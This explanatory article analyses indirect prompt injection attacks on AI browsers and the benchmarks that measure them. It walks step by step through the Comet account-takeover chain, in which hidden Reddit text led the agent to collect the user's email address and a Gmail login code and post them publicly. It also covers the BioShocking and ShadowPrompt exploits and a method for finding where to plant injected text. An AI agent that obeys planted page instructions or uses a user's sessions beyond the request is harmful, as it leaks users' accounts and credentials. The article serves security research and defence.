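# What attackers needed in disclosed AI browser exploits, and what prompt injection benchmarks assume

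## AI browsers, planted instructions and success rates

An AI browser is a web browser or browser extension with a built-in AI model that reads pages and can click, type and navigate for the user. Examples include OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas, Perplexity's Comet and Google's Chrome with Gemini. When a user asks for a summary of a discussion thread or for a flight to be booked, the model works through the pages the task requires. Those pages influence what it does next, so anyone who can put text on one of them has some chance of steering it. Security researchers have demonstrated such takeovers on products that people use, and academic groups have built tests that measure how often they succeed. The measured success rates are easy to misread because a real attack depends on several conditions of the page, the user and the browser, and test designers choose which of these to assume.

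### The agent loop

*The Agent Clicks Approve* (Hossen, 2026) describes a browser agent as a loop. The user states a task once, in ordinary language. The surrounding software turns the current page into a form that the model can read. The model replies with its next step or steps, such as opening an address, clicking a button, entering text or ending the task, and the software performs them. The loop then repeats on the resulting page. The agent also builds up what *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) calls an interaction history, a record of the user's instructions and the agent's observations and responses. Anything the agent read on one site therefore stays available to it on the next.

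*Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) separates agents that receive only a screenshot, and choose screen coordinates to click, from agents that also receive a numbered list of the page's buttons, links and fields. An attacker's text that sits in a page's code without showing on the screen can reach the second kind of agent but not the first.

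Language models process instructions and data as a single sequence of tokens, or word fragments, according to Google's (2026) guidance for developers of browser agents. The model therefore receives the user's request and the page's content as the same kind of text. Developers can separate the page's content with special markers, or encode it, and instruct the model to treat it as data. Google calls this spotlighting and classes it as a probabilistic defence because it makes the model less likely to follow instructions in the page but doesn't guarantee that it won't.

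Indirect prompt injection exploits this weakness. The attacker places instructions in content that the AI reads while working for someone else, such as a page, a comment, an image, a message or an invitation. The attack is called "indirect" to distinguish it from one in which the hostile text is in the user's own request. Khodayari, Acharya, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, trace the vulnerability to applications that combine developer instructions with third-party data in one natural-language context and cannot reliably keep the two separate. They also searched 1.2 billion web addresses for planted text and confirmed about 12,000 instances, so the practice already exists outside the laboratory.

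A filter cannot tell whether an instruction in a document is legitimate by inspecting the text alone. Chang, Nikolić and colleagues (2026), in *The Devil is in the Context*, give the example of a document containing an instruction to send the finished report to a certain address. If the user wants a summary, the agent should treat that instruction as content to report on, but if the user has told the agent to carry out the document's instructions, it is a legitimate order.

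### Logged-in sessions and the same-origin policy

A logged-in session is a site's record that the browser's user has signed in. The browser proves this with each request, typically by sending a cookie, a small piece of data the site stored in the browser earlier. When an agent works in that browser, its requests carry the same proof, so the site accepts them as part of the user's session.

People stay signed in to many sites at once, and ordinary browsers use the same-origin policy to stop one site from reading another's data. *The Web Origin Concept* (2011), an Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) standard, describes the policy's purpose as preventing malicious site operators from interfering with benign sites. Without the policy, a hostile page in one tab could read a bank's page in another.

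Under the same-origin policy, a script running on one page may read data from a second page only if the two pages have the same origin, meaning the same scheme (http or https), host name and port number. Wang and colleagues write the origin of a page *w* as o(*w*) = (scheme, host, port). The http and https versions of an address have different origins, and so do the versions with and without the leading "www".

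The same-origin policy governs scripts, so it does not stop a person from reading an account number on one page and typing it into another. Browsers are designed on the assumption that the person meant to do so. An agent can likewise read one site, keep what it read in its interaction history and type it into a second site, without any script reaching across origins. Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026), in *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, examined seven AI browsers in early 2026 and concluded that in several of them the policy is only as strong as the agent's resistance to prompt injection. Others gave the agent much less access to pages, which made it less useful, so a hijacked agent's reach depends on the product.

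Security researchers have long called this structure a confused deputy. In Hossen's retelling of the original case, a compiler had permission to write to a billing file and also let callers name its output file. When a caller gave the billing file's name, the compiler used its own permission to overwrite that file. In an AI browser, the user's session supplies the authority and a page can supply the target. The agent may use that authority on that target unless something checks that the two belong together.

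### Disclosures and benchmarks

A disclosure is a published report of a working attack on a named product, usually after the researchers have told its maker. In 2025, Chaikin and Sahib's *Agentic Browser Security* reported one such attack on the Comet browser. A disclosure shows that an attack worked at least once, on a particular version with a particular set-up. The researchers need not record how many attempts failed first, so readers cannot work out a success rate from the report. Makers may still require a complete attack. Roesner and Kohlbrenner stole data across origins in a test on ChatGPT Atlas, but OpenAI declined their report because it lacked a full end-to-end prompt injection attack.

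A benchmark is a repeatable test made up of websites (usually imitations), user tasks, attacks, a rule for counting successes, and a threat model, which states what the attacker controls, knows and wants. The main result is an attack success rate, the share of test runs that the rule counts as successes. This rate is well suited to comparison. Parker (2025), in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, explains that Google's browser team generates hostile test sites automatically and uses the success rate as immediate feedback on engineering changes. If the rate rises after a change, the browser has become weaker against those attacks, and the team can see this without knowing how much danger a real user faces.

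A benchmark's attack success rate does not measure safety in general. Chang and colleagues sorted attacks by nine properties, including whether the user can see the planted text and whether it takes effect only under some condition. They then examined nine benchmarks and found that most covered a small part of the possibilities. All nine together left 13% of the pairwise combinations untested. A benchmark with thousands of cases may test only a handful of distinct attack types, so a low success rate on it is little evidence of safety against the types it leaves out.

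Benchmarks also differ in what they count as success. Zhang and colleagues note that some studies count a first click on planted content, while others require the agent to achieve the attacker's objective, so two tests can report very different rates for the same behaviour.

### From planted text to the attacker's goal

Splitting an attack of this kind into stages makes the numbers easier to compare. First, the attacker places text where an agent might read it. Exposure occurs when the agent reads that text. Engagement occurs when the agent takes a first step the attacker wanted, such as opening a link. Completion occurs when the attacker achieves the whole goal, such as getting private data sent somewhere they can see it.

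Let T stand for the text being in place, E for exposure, G for engagement and C for completion. The overall probability is then

P(C) = P(T) × P(E | T) × P(G | E) × P(C | G)

where the vertical bar means "given that". The product works because each event requires the one before it. If an agent could reach the attacker's goal without ever reading the planted text, the formula would need further terms for those cases. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026), in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, checked this for agents that search the web and write reports. Their planted text promoted an invented name, and no report mentioned that name unless the agent had received the text, so they could write the probability of a mention as exposure times mention given exposure.

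P(T) is the chance that the attacker can get the text into place and that it stays there. It depends on who may write to the page and on whether a moderator or spam filter removes the text. It is close to 1 for a page the attacker owns.

P(E | T) is the chance that the agent reads the text once it is there. The attacker usually has little influence over this, and *Beyond Instruction Override* (2026) calls such attacks passive because whoever plants the content cannot control whether or when an agent reads it. *The Window Is in the Reasoning* (2026) places exposure at the first step at which the agent's context contains the planted text, which is also the earliest point at which any monitor could see it. Small changes in a task can change this probability considerably. *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (2026) reports that, in 20 scenarios with tool-using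 agents, the odds of success over the first three positions fell to roughly a third of their previous value with each further turn before the text appeared. This happened because more of the tasks had finished before the agent reached the text.

P(G | E) is the chance that an agent that has read the text acts on it. This chance depends on the model's training, any filters and the wording of the text. For attacks on web pages, *ANGLER* (Huang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) measures P(G | E) as the share of runs in which the agent activates a planted link or button.

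P(C | G) is the probability that an agent that has taken the first step completes the attacker's task. The agent may instead lose track of that task, meet a confirmation request or return to the user's task. Huang and colleagues count an attack as complete only if the unauthorised change to the test website is absent at the start of the run and present at the end, so a change that disappears during the run does not count. Zhang and colleagues divide the steps differently. Their "diversion", the agent's arrival on the attacker's page, is engagement in the sense used here. Their "engagement" is the next event, when the agent interacts with that page, and their "compromise" is completion.

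Data from an email assistant show how the factors combine. *Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling* (Hashmi, Patel and Yin, 2026) analysed 461,640 entries to a public challenge in which participants sent hostile emails to a defended assistant. The assistant retrieved about 98.2% of the emails. About 1.7% of all entries got past the defences and caused the assistant to use a tool, and 0.72% achieved the full objective. Every email had already been sent, so P(T) is 1. Dividing each figure by the one before gives 0.98 for exposure, 0.017 for engagement given exposure and 0.42 for completion given engagement. Multiplying these gives the overall success rate of about 0.7%.

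Nearly all the protection came at the engagement stage. Once an entry had triggered a tool, it succeeded more than 40% of the time. In a browser, exposure could be much lower than 98%, because the user may never visit the page that holds the text. The overall success rate was 0.72%, but with this many entries that still comes to about 3,300 successes. *Building Browser Agents* (2025) argues that even very small failure rates are unacceptable for agents with access to email, banking and company software.

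The formula is valid only if all four factors describe the same planted text, the same agent and the same sort of user. For example, multiplying an exposure figure from a study that used an ordinary-looking comment by an engagement figure from a study that used a conspicuous pop-up gives a meaningless result.

### Generous and strict assumptions

Few benchmarks measure all four factors. Most set one or more by design, and the direction of the resulting error depends on which.

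When a test gives its attacker more than a real attacker would have, its score overstates the risk. Suppose a test places the planted text on the first page the agent must open, so that every run is exposed to it, and the attack is completed in 25% of runs. If real users' agents came across such text in one task out of a thousand, the chance per task would be 0.025%. The 25% correctly measures how often the attack is completed after exposure. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov similarly criticise earlier studies of poisoned document collections for generally assuming that the attacker can write to the collection, which is often unrealistic where an organisation curates it.

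Researchers sometimes make such an assumption on purpose, to isolate one stage of an attack. *Your Agent, Their Asset* (2026) describes experiments on OpenClaw, an AI agent that keeps files between sessions, in which the poisoned content was already in the agent's files at the start. The first phase of the attack therefore succeeded in every run by construction, so the researchers could measure the second phase on its own.

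Under a strict assumption, the test attacker lacks something that a real attacker has, so the score understates the risk. For example, many benchmarks use attack texts that are written in advance and never changed, while a real attacker can see that a text failed and rewrite it. Huang and colleagues compared the two approaches on the same tasks with the same number of runs. Across eight agents, attacks that did not adapt succeeded in 15.2% of runs on average, and attacks that an automated attacker revised based on earlier results succeeded in 20.4%.

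One score can combine both kinds of assumption. Huang and colleagues' benchmark also includes attacks that append hostile text to the user's own instruction, which someone who can only write on a web page cannot do. An average over all its attack types therefore mixes cases that are too easy for such an attacker with cases that may be too hard, and it is not obvious whether the result is too high or too low.

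## One attack on the Comet browser beside one benchmark

A benchmark comes with a stated threat model, but readers of a disclosure usually have to work out for themselves what had to be true of the attacker, the victim or the browser for the attack to work. They can find most of these conditions by asking six questions: where the injected text was, who brought the agent there, what the user asked, which accounts were open, how many tries there were, and what counted as success. The same questions also help identify a benchmark's assumptions. Brave's attack on the Comet browser and WASP, a benchmark from Meta, are a convenient pair for trying out the questions because the attacker in both has an ordinary account on somebody else's website.

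### The attack on Comet

In 2025, Brave was extending Leo, the AI assistant in its web browser, to carry out tasks on websites. Brave's engineers looked at how other products did this, including Comet, a browser from the AI search company Perplexity. Artem Chaikin, a security engineer at Brave, found that Comet passed part of the open page to its language model without marking which words came from the page and which from the user. Chaikin and coauthor Sahib published the finding with a demonstration on 20 August 2025.

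1. A comment on a Reddit post contains the attacker's instructions. Reddit's spoiler tag, which covers text until a reader clicks on it, keeps them out of sight.
2. The user opens the post and presses Comet's button for summarising the current page. The user does nothing more after this.
3. Comet's assistant processes the comment with the rest of the page and starts to carry out the instructions.
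4. It opens the user's Perplexity account page and finds the email address there.
5. It opens a variant address of the Perplexity site, which the browser treats as a different site, and starts a login with that email address. Perplexity emails a one-time code to the user.
6. It opens Gmail, where the user is already signed in, and reads the code.
7. It replies to the Reddit comment with the email address and the code.

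The attacker reads the reply and uses the two items to take over the Perplexity account.

The fifth step was necessary because the user already had an open session at Perplexity's normal address, so a visit there would not have produced a login code. The session did not apply at the variant address, so the assistant could begin a new login there. The assistant carried the email address and the code between sites itself, so the same-origin policy did not block this.

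### What the attack needed and what was convenient

A simple way to tell whether an item was a prerequisite or only a detail of the demonstration is to ask whether the attacker could have reached the goal without it.

The attacker needed text on a page that the victim would open. The page didn't have to be on Reddit. Chaikin and Sahib also mention Facebook posts and websites that the attacker owns. A comment on a busy site saves the attacker the work of luring anyone. The attack didn't require the spoiler tag either, because Comet's model received the covered text anyway, but the tag reduced the chance that the user would notice something odd before pressing the button.

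The user had to ask for something that made the assistant read the comment. Pressing the summary button did this, and Chaikin and Sahib expect that typing a request for the page's key points would have worked too. One advantage of the button for an attacker is that it presumably sends much the same request every time, so the attacker can predict the user's task without knowing anything about the user.

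Several prerequisites concerned the browser. The assistant had to treat the page's text as instructions, and it had to be able to leave the page it was summarising and use the user's sessions on other sites. It also had to start a login, open a mailbox and post a public reply without asking for approval. Chaikin and Sahib propose protections that closely match these prerequisites. They want browsers to separate the user's words from the page's, check each proposed action against the user's request, ask the user before any sensitive step, and keep ordinary browsing apart from the mode in which an assistant can act. Any one of these protections would have stopped the attack if it had worked reliably.

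The attack needed the victim's mailbox, because the code arrived there, and a Perplexity account, because that was what the attacker wanted to take over. The open Perplexity session was less important. It supplied the email address, which an open Gmail page also displays, and it was the reason for the detour through the variant address. The victim was probably signed in to Reddit too, since the attack ended with a reply there and Reddit accepts comments only from signed-in users, although Chaikin and Sahib do not list a Reddit session.

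The attacker also needed somewhere to read the stolen data. This attack used the Reddit thread, and Chaikin and Sahib name a server under the attacker's control as the alternative. One-time codes normally expire within minutes, so a person or program also had to be watching the thread when the reply appeared. An attacker who wanted the contents of a mailbox would not have faced that deadline.

Most of these substitutions are reasonable to expect but undemonstrated. Chaikin and Sahib demonstrated one attack chain and mention banking sites and saved passwords as further targets without showing an attack on either.

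### The fixes

Brave says it discovered the problem on 25 July 2025 and reported it to Perplexity the same day. Perplexity acknowledged the report on 27 July and put a first fix in place. Brave tested again the next day, found the fix incomplete and sent further details. On 11 August it told Perplexity that it would publish in a week, and on 13 August its final test suggested that Perplexity had fixed the problem. Brave published on 20 August. It later added an update saying that further testing had shown Perplexity still had not fully dealt with this kind of attack, and that Brave had reported it again.

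Brave's tests of the attack on Comet gave different results over a few weeks. The first fix stopped only some of the attempts. The attempts on 13 August failed, but some in later tests succeeded, perhaps because Brave had tried different variants or Comet had changed in between. A report that a maker has fixed a prompt injection usually means that the attempts made on a given day failed.

### WASP's attacker and tasks

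*WASP* (Evtimov, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) aims to test agents against an attacker with realistic powers. It criticizes earlier work for often giving the attacker control of a whole website. Somebody who controls a shop's checkout page doesn't need to hijack an agent, because they can collect card numbers from every visitor. Other tests drew coloured text or pop-ups over pages without explaining how an outsider could put them there.

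WASP runs on private copies of two sites: GitLab, where programmers store code and discuss problems in threads called issues, and a Reddit-like forum that uses the open-source software Postmill. Both contain real pages copied from the original sites, and both come from VisualWebArena, an older test of how well agents do ordinary web tasks. The attacker can open an issue or write a post, and can add comments, but cannot change the page's layout, create pop-ups or edit other people's comments. The attacker also cannot see inside the agent, a condition called black-box access.

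The benchmark has 21 attacker goals, 12 on GitLab and nine on the forum. They include deleting the user's project, making the attacker's account an owner of it, and changing the email address on the user's forum account. Evtimov and colleagues checked by hand that each goal could be achieved on the copied sites, because earlier benchmarks had included goals that no agent could carry out, or harmless ones such as printing a phrase.

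The user's tasks are much simpler. On GitLab, the user asks the agent to comment on a given issue or give it a thumbs-up. On the forum, the user asks it to comment on a given post or upvote it. Pairing each of the 21 attacker goals with two user tasks gives 42 scenarios. Each scenario comes in two formats, one with the attacker's request written out on the page and one with it carried in a link, which makes 84 cases.

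Every WASP run starts on the page with the planted text. *ceLLMate* (2025), a paper on confining browser agents, notes that both GitLab tasks give the agent the issue's URL. *AgentWatcher* (2026), which tests a monitor for planted instructions, reports that in all 84 cases the text appears only on the first page the agent sees. In terms of the four factors, WASP sets P(T) to 1 and P(E | T) very close to 1, and measures what happens after that.

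Most of the agents start signed in to the site. The exception is Anthropic's reference software for letting Claude operate a desktop computer, where the agent receives a user name and password and signs in itself. Agents can take a limited number of actions, and Claude sometimes used them all browsing unrelated parts of a site. Later studies that use the benchmark set different limits. One that reran the cases in 2026 stopped ordinary agents after 30 steps, while another allowed 120.

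### Two measures of success

WASP reports two attack success rates. For partial success, which Evtimov and colleagues call intermediate, a language model (GPT-4o) reads the agent's reasoning and actions and judges whether the planted text diverted it from the user's task. This is close to engagement, but it also counts what the agent intends. Full success, called end-to-end, is completion, and a fixed rule tests for it by checking the final state of the site or whether the user's data reached the attacker's server. WASP also records how often the agent finishes the user's own task, since an agent that refused all work would otherwise look perfectly safe.

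Across 13 combinations of model, software and defence, the attacks' partial success rate ranged from 16.7% to 85.7% and their full success rate from 0% to 16.7%.

| Agent | Partial success | Full success |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, page as text | 32.1% | 1.2% |
| GPT-4o, page as text plus labelled screenshot | 42.9% | 3.6% |
| The same, with a warning about planted text | 22.6% | 1.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, screenshots | 58.3% | 6.0% |
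| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, screenshots | 53.6% | 3.6% |
| OpenAI o1, tool instructions in the system message | 85.7% | 16.7% |
| OpenAI o1, tool instructions in the developer message | 58.3% | 15.5% |

The two o1 rows differ only in which part of the model's input described its tools, and that changed partial success by 27 percentage points. Differences in the right-hand column are mostly too small to interpret. With 84 cases, each success adds 1.2 points, so GPT-4o's 3.6% is three completed attacks and its 1.2% is one.

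Dividing finished attacks by diversions gives the last factor in the formula, P(C | G). The text diverted the more vulnerable o1 agent in 72 cases, and the agent finished the attack in 14, a ratio of about 0.19. GPT-4o with screenshots was diverted in 36 cases and finished the attack in 3, a ratio of about 0.08. Both calculations assume that every finished attack was also a diversion. Evtimov and colleagues attribute the gap between diversions and finished attacks largely to the agents' lack of skill.

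The planted text in the main results mentions the user's exact task, which assumes that the attacker knows it. Evtimov and colleagues also tested a general text, written without that knowledge, on two agents that had the warning. Partial success fell from 22.6% to 7.1% for GPT-4o and from 50.0% to 32.1% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Full success stayed at 1.2% for GPT-4o and fell from 3.6% to zero for Claude. Someone who leaves a comment for any visitor to find normally wouldn't know the visitor's task, but in the Comet attack the summary button may have made it predictable.

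The format of the text also mattered. One of WASP's two formats diverted Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 85.7% of cases and the other in 31.0%. The 58.3% in the table is the average of the two and would change if the benchmark mixed the formats differently.

### Newer runs of the same test

All these models date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones have replaced them. Chow, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm*, ran the 84 cases on Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. They tested ordinary agents in two forms, one that could only use the browser and one that could also send requests directly to the site's API.

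Partial success still reached 52.8% on the forum, for Gemini with both tools. On GitLab, the attacks never diverted either form of the Claude agent. Full success was zero everywhere except on the forum for DeepSeek with both tools, at 5.6% (two of 36 cases). Chow and colleagues wrote their own agent software, so the change since 2025 isn't due to the models alone.

Their paper also shows why it matters how a benchmark defines success. The headline attack success rate for browser-only agents, 25.5%, is the average of six partial success rates, for three models on two sites. The same agents finished none of the attacks, so the figure does not measure the chance of losing a project or an account.

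In *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees*, Nikolić, Zverev and colleagues (2026) found that WASP's original attacks no longer succeeded against recent models. They also noticed that WASP's design lets an agent comment on an issue without reading its description, where the attack text is planted. So they changed the user's task to one that depends on the description, replaced a conspicuous issue title, and rewrote the attacks. For some goals, an attacking model revised the text after failures, for up to five rounds. On the 12 GitLab goals, the new versions succeeded against Claude Sonnet 4 without a defence in 17% of cases, plus or minus 8 points. Nikolić and colleagues call this a lower bound because stronger attacks might do better.

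The user task, the planted text and the number of tries all changed together, so we can't tell how much each contributed to the 17%. But the result does show that the near-zero score on the original cases was partly due to the cases themselves. *ceLLMate* makes the same criticism of WASP's fixed attacks, and its experiments avoid them by using scripts to carry out the 12 GitLab goals directly, as though an attacker had already taken over the agent.

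Chow and colleagues and Nikolić and colleagues were each presenting a defence and used ordinary agents as the comparison, so they had some reason to want the undefended agents to look vulnerable. This makes the near-zero rate of fully successful attacks in the first study more persuasive.

### Six questions for both

| Question | Brave's attack on Comet | WASP |
|---|---|---|
| Where was the text? | In a comment on a Reddit post, under a spoiler tag | In an issue on a copy of GitLab, or a post on a copy of a forum |
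| Who brought the agent there? | The user, who opened the post | The test, which starts the agent on that page |
| What did the user ask? | A summary of the page | A comment on the issue or post, or a thumbs-up or upvote |
| Which accounts were open? | Perplexity and Gmail, and by implication Reddit | One account, on the site with the planted text |
| How many tries were there? | Unstated; at least one worked | 84 cases per agent, each with a fixed text |
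| What counted as success? | The email address and login code appeared where the attacker could read them | Partial: a model judged the agent diverted. Full: the attacker's goal was reached |

The answers to the first question are nearly the same, so WASP is a fair model of the position Brave's attacker held. In the second row, Brave's user happened to open the right post, and WASP's agent always does, so neither source shows how often a real user would come across a comment like the attacker's.

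The largest difference is in the accounts row. All of WASP's goals concern the site that holds the planted text, and the most an agent does elsewhere is open an address belonging to the attacker. None of the 84 cases requires the agent to enter a second signed-in account, whereas the Comet attack required it because the code was in Gmail. An agent trained to be careful about project settings could therefore score zero on WASP and still be open to a chain like Brave's if it treated checking the user's mail as normal. Conversely, a browser that kept each task to a single site would have stopped Brave's chain but would still allow most of WASP's attacks.

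The user's request also affects how suspicious the attack looks. A request for a summary gives the assistant no reason to open another site or post anything, so a check on the assistant's actions could have rejected the first step of the Comet attack. In WASP, users ask the agent to change something on the site, so an attack that also changes something there is harder to tell apart from the task.

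### What Brave's disclosure leaves out

Chaikin and Sahib do not record how many wordings failed before one succeeded, or how often that one worked on repeat runs, so their success rate can't be calculated. A language model can respond differently to the same page on different runs, so an attack that works once in twenty attempts could produce the same demonstration as one that works nineteen times.

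The disclosure also gives no version of Comet, though its timeline partly makes up for this by showing when Brave tested. Even a version number would not have identified exactly what Brave tested, because the model runs on Perplexity's servers and Perplexity could change its behaviour without the user installing anything. Someone who repeats the test today and fails cannot tell whether Perplexity fixed the fault, Perplexity replaced the model, or the attack failed by chance.

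Brave, which published the attack, sells a competing browser with an assistant, Leo, that was about to do the same job as Comet's. In the same post, Brave promises that Leo will have strong protections. The post was the first in a series on the security of AI browsers, and Brave chose which products to examine and which findings to publish. Its comparison had included Nanobrowser, another AI browsing tool, but the published attack concerns Comet. There was no equivalent result for Leo, whose ability to browse for the user was still in development.

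This interest does little to undermine the central claim, because Perplexity had a strong incentive to dispute the report but acknowledged the vulnerability within two days and changed its product. Brave's wider statement that the attack shows how easy such assistants are to manipulate has much weaker support, because ease depends on how many attempts failed, which Brave did not publish.

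## Where the attacker can put text

Brave's attacker and WASP's both write from an ordinary account on somebody else's site. Other attackers write from other positions, which differ in how hard they are to reach, who is likely to read the text, and how much of the page the attacker controls. Leaving a comment, for example, is far easier than altering a bank's login page, which almost nobody can do. A benchmark that copies a website and inserts the text itself sets P(T), the chance that the text is in place, to 1 in both cases. Readers therefore have to check the threat model to find out which position the test assumed, because they can't work it out from the success rate alone.

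### Comments, invitations and advertisements

To post a comment or a review, the attacker needs an account, which is usually free. The text is a few lines among many, and the site controls how high it appears, how much of it is shown and whether it stays up. The attacker can choose the thread but not who reads it. A job posting or a marketplace listing takes a little more effort, but the attacker writes the whole description, and people who open it normally want to read that particular page.

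An attacker can send text to a chosen person or team in an email, a calendar invitation or an issue on a programming project. The attacker needs an address or the name of a public project, and the message has to get past a spam filter or an attentive project owner. The victim's agent may well read it, because people ask assistants to go through their mail and open issues. *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (Korgul, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes two cases from 2025. Text hidden in an email manipulated Google's Gemini in Gmail, and an issue on GitHub sent ChatGPT Operator, a web agent from OpenAI, to a site run by the attacker, which extracted the user's private data.

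An attacker can place text in an advertisement, but this costs money, and the network that sells the space may check the buyer and the content. The text then appears on other companies' pages, and the attacker can choose the audience by subject or region. Many advertisements are mainly images, and browsers usually load them in a separate frame, so whether an agent receives the text depends on how its software handles images and frames.

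### A page the attacker owns

An attacker can run a web page for a few dollars a year, but bringing visitors to it through a link, a search result or an advertisement costs more. The attacker controls everything on the page, with no moderator to interfere, and can show the agent new text at each step.

In June 2026 LayerX, a company that sells browser security software, published an attack of this kind called BioShocking. LayerX built a page with a puzzle whose rules rewarded wrong answers, and the user asked the agent to play. Once the agent had accepted the rules, the last step of the game sent it to an address that redirected to the user's GitHub repository. The agent copied login credentials from the repository, and the attacker obtained them. LayerX reports that the attack worked on all six tools it tried: ChatGPT Atlas, Comet, Fellou, Genspark Browser, Sigma Browser and Anthropic's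 Claude extension for Chrome.

An attacker could easily set up the page, but the user also had to open it, ask the agent to play the game and be signed in to GitHub, and the redirect had to lead to a repository with credentials in a readable file. LayerX arranged all of this in a controlled environment with a plain test file. An outside attacker would need to know the address of a repository worth stealing from, or choose a target whose address is the same for everyone. LayerX reports one outcome per tool and doesn't give the number of attempts, so "six out of six" is the number of vulnerable products, not the attack's success rate on any one of them.

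LayerX sent its report to Perplexity on 20 October 2025, to OpenAI, Fellou, Genspark and Sigma on 30 October, and to Anthropic on 26 January 2026. According to LayerX, OpenAI fixed its browser, Anthropic's patch failed, and Fellou, Genspark and Sigma did not respond. LayerX lists its report to Perplexity as "closed / ignored". Infosecurity Magazine contacted the companies, but its article *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials*, dated 24 June 2026, quotes no reply from any of them.

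### A flaw in a trusted company's site

A more skilled attacker can look for a mistake in a site that the browser or its assistant already trusts. Koi Security's *ShadowPrompt* describes one that affected Anthropic's Claude extension for Chrome, which had more than three million users. The extension treated requests from any web address under claude.ai as though the user had typed them. One of those addresses hosted a CAPTCHA supplied by Arkose Labs. An outdated copy of the CAPTCHA software was still online, and a flaw in it let any website run code at that address.

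The victim only had to have a vulnerable version of the extension and open the attacker's page. The attack required no click, permission or request to the assistant. In a demonstration, Koi Security stole a Google account access token, which gave lasting access to the victim's mail, files and contacts.

The instructions in this attack arrived as the user's own request rather than in content the AI was reading for the user, so strictly speaking it is not indirect prompt injection. A defence that marks page content as data, such as spotlighting, has nothing to mark. The attack also bypassed the exposure stage, since opening the page was enough to deliver the instructions to the model.

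The two flaws were rare, and ordinary repairs closed them. Koi Security reported the problem to Anthropic on 26 December 2025 and received confirmation the next day. On 15 January 2026 Anthropic changed the extension to accept requests only from claude.ai, which stopped the attack. Anthropic closed the report on 27 January, then reopened it two days later because people with older versions of the extension were still at risk from the CAPTCHA flaw. Arkose Labs fixed that flaw on 19 February, and Koi Security's final test on 24 February found nothing left to repair. The Hacker News (2026) reported the finding in March. In Comet, by contrast, Brave was still finding attacks that worked after Perplexity's fixes. Anthropic could specify exactly which address to accept, but no maker can write an equally exact rule for which sentences a model should obey.

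LayerX found a different flaw in the same extension that let any other installed extension, even one with no special permissions, send Claude instructions. To exploit it, an attacker has to persuade the victim to install an extension or take over one the victim already has. Anthropic replied that it knew of the problem and would fix it in the next version, but LayerX says the fix was partial and the flaw could still be exploited.

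WASP, TRAP and MUZZLE cannot measure attacks like these two. They run a model inside research or open-source agent software, so a mistake in Anthropic's extension has no effect on their scores.

### What the tests let the attacker edit

Some older tests gave the attacker access to a page's code. *MUZZLE* (Syros, Kerschbaumer et al., 2026) describes one called AdvAgent, which trains a model to write instructions for selected HTML fields and tries them on frozen copies of pages. On a live site, usually only the owner or someone who had broken in could change those fields. WASP's designers objected to this assumption as too generous to the attacker. More recent tests limit the attacker to what an outsider can write.

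TRAP is a benchmark built on copies of Amazon, Gmail, Google Calendar, LinkedIn, DoorDash and Upwork. Korgul and colleagues chose these sites because users can write in many places on them, including reviews, posts, comments and profiles. Their software can overwrite any text on a page, but the benchmark changes only text that users could plausibly edit. For most tasks it uses a single place per site, such as the address field of a calendar event. Eighteen user tasks combined with 35 attack templates make 630 cases. The agent fails a case if it clicks the planted link or button. Six models did so in 25% of runs on average, ranging from 13% for GPT-5 to 43% for DeepSeek-R1.

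The buttons make TRAP's attacker stronger than a real one. Most sites let users add text and links to a review or a post, but not working buttons. An email can, however, contain a link that looks like a button. Korgul and colleagues found buttons more than three times as effective as links. If that ratio holds across the whole benchmark and each form makes up half of the cases, an average success rate of 25% implies at most about 12.5% for links and at least 37.5% for buttons. The link figure would be the better estimate for an attacker who can only post comments.

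MUZZLE searches for the place to put the attacker's text. Syros and colleagues assume an attacker who has an ordinary account, can submit comments, form entries, profile text and messages, and can run their own websites. The attacker can also study a copy of the agent beforehand and observe the exchanges between the agent and its language model.

1. The agent carries out the user's task with no attack present, while MUZZLE records the page elements it comes across.
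2. A language model ranks those elements by how visible they are to the agent, how much access an outsider would need to change them, and how much text fits before the site cuts it off.
3. An attacking agent puts a harmless placeholder in the highest-ranked place, acting as a user of the site would.
4. The user's agent repeats the task, and MUZZLE notes the point at which the placeholder enters the model's input.
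5. MUZZLE replaces the placeholder with the attacker's instructions. If these never reach the model, or arrive cut short, it moves to the next place on the list.

Syros and colleagues ran the search on a code-hosting site, a forum and a classified advertisements site. The options on each site were a title, a main text and a reply, and the reply worked best. On the code-hosting site, anyone with a standard account could comment on an existing issue, while a new issue might have attracted scrutiny. On the forum, new posts mostly failed because other posts quickly buried them and the agent never saw them.

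*INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) covers command-line agents, not browser agents, but it is useful here because it separates the document that holds the attacker's text from the position within that document. It assumes that the attacker has prepared some of the material in advance, for instance by contributing a file to a public project, leaving a comment on a programming forum or controlling a service's error messages. The researchers planted 56 attacks across 40 tasks, wherever a task had a suitable place, and a language model judged that 19.6% of attacks succeeded on average across 19 models.

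INFUSE can insert text at the start, in the middle or at the end of a document, or replace the document. Of its 56 attacks, 50 put text at the end, five put it at the start, one replaces the document, and none use the middle. The 19.6% is therefore almost entirely a result for text at the end of a file or output. The attacks at the start also make different requests from those at the end, so comparing the two groups would mix the effect of position with the effect of the request.

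| Test | What the attacker can change | How the test picks the place |
|---|---|---|
| AdvAgent | Selected fields in a page's code | The designers fix it |
| WASP | An issue on a copy of GitLab, or a post on a forum | The designers fix it |
| TRAP | Text that some user of the site can edit | The designers fix it, usually one place per site |
| MUZZLE | Anything an ordinary user can submit, plus the attacker's own site | A search among the elements the agent met |
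| INFUSE | Files, settings, archives and command output prepared in advance | Matching of attacks to tasks, nearly always at the end |

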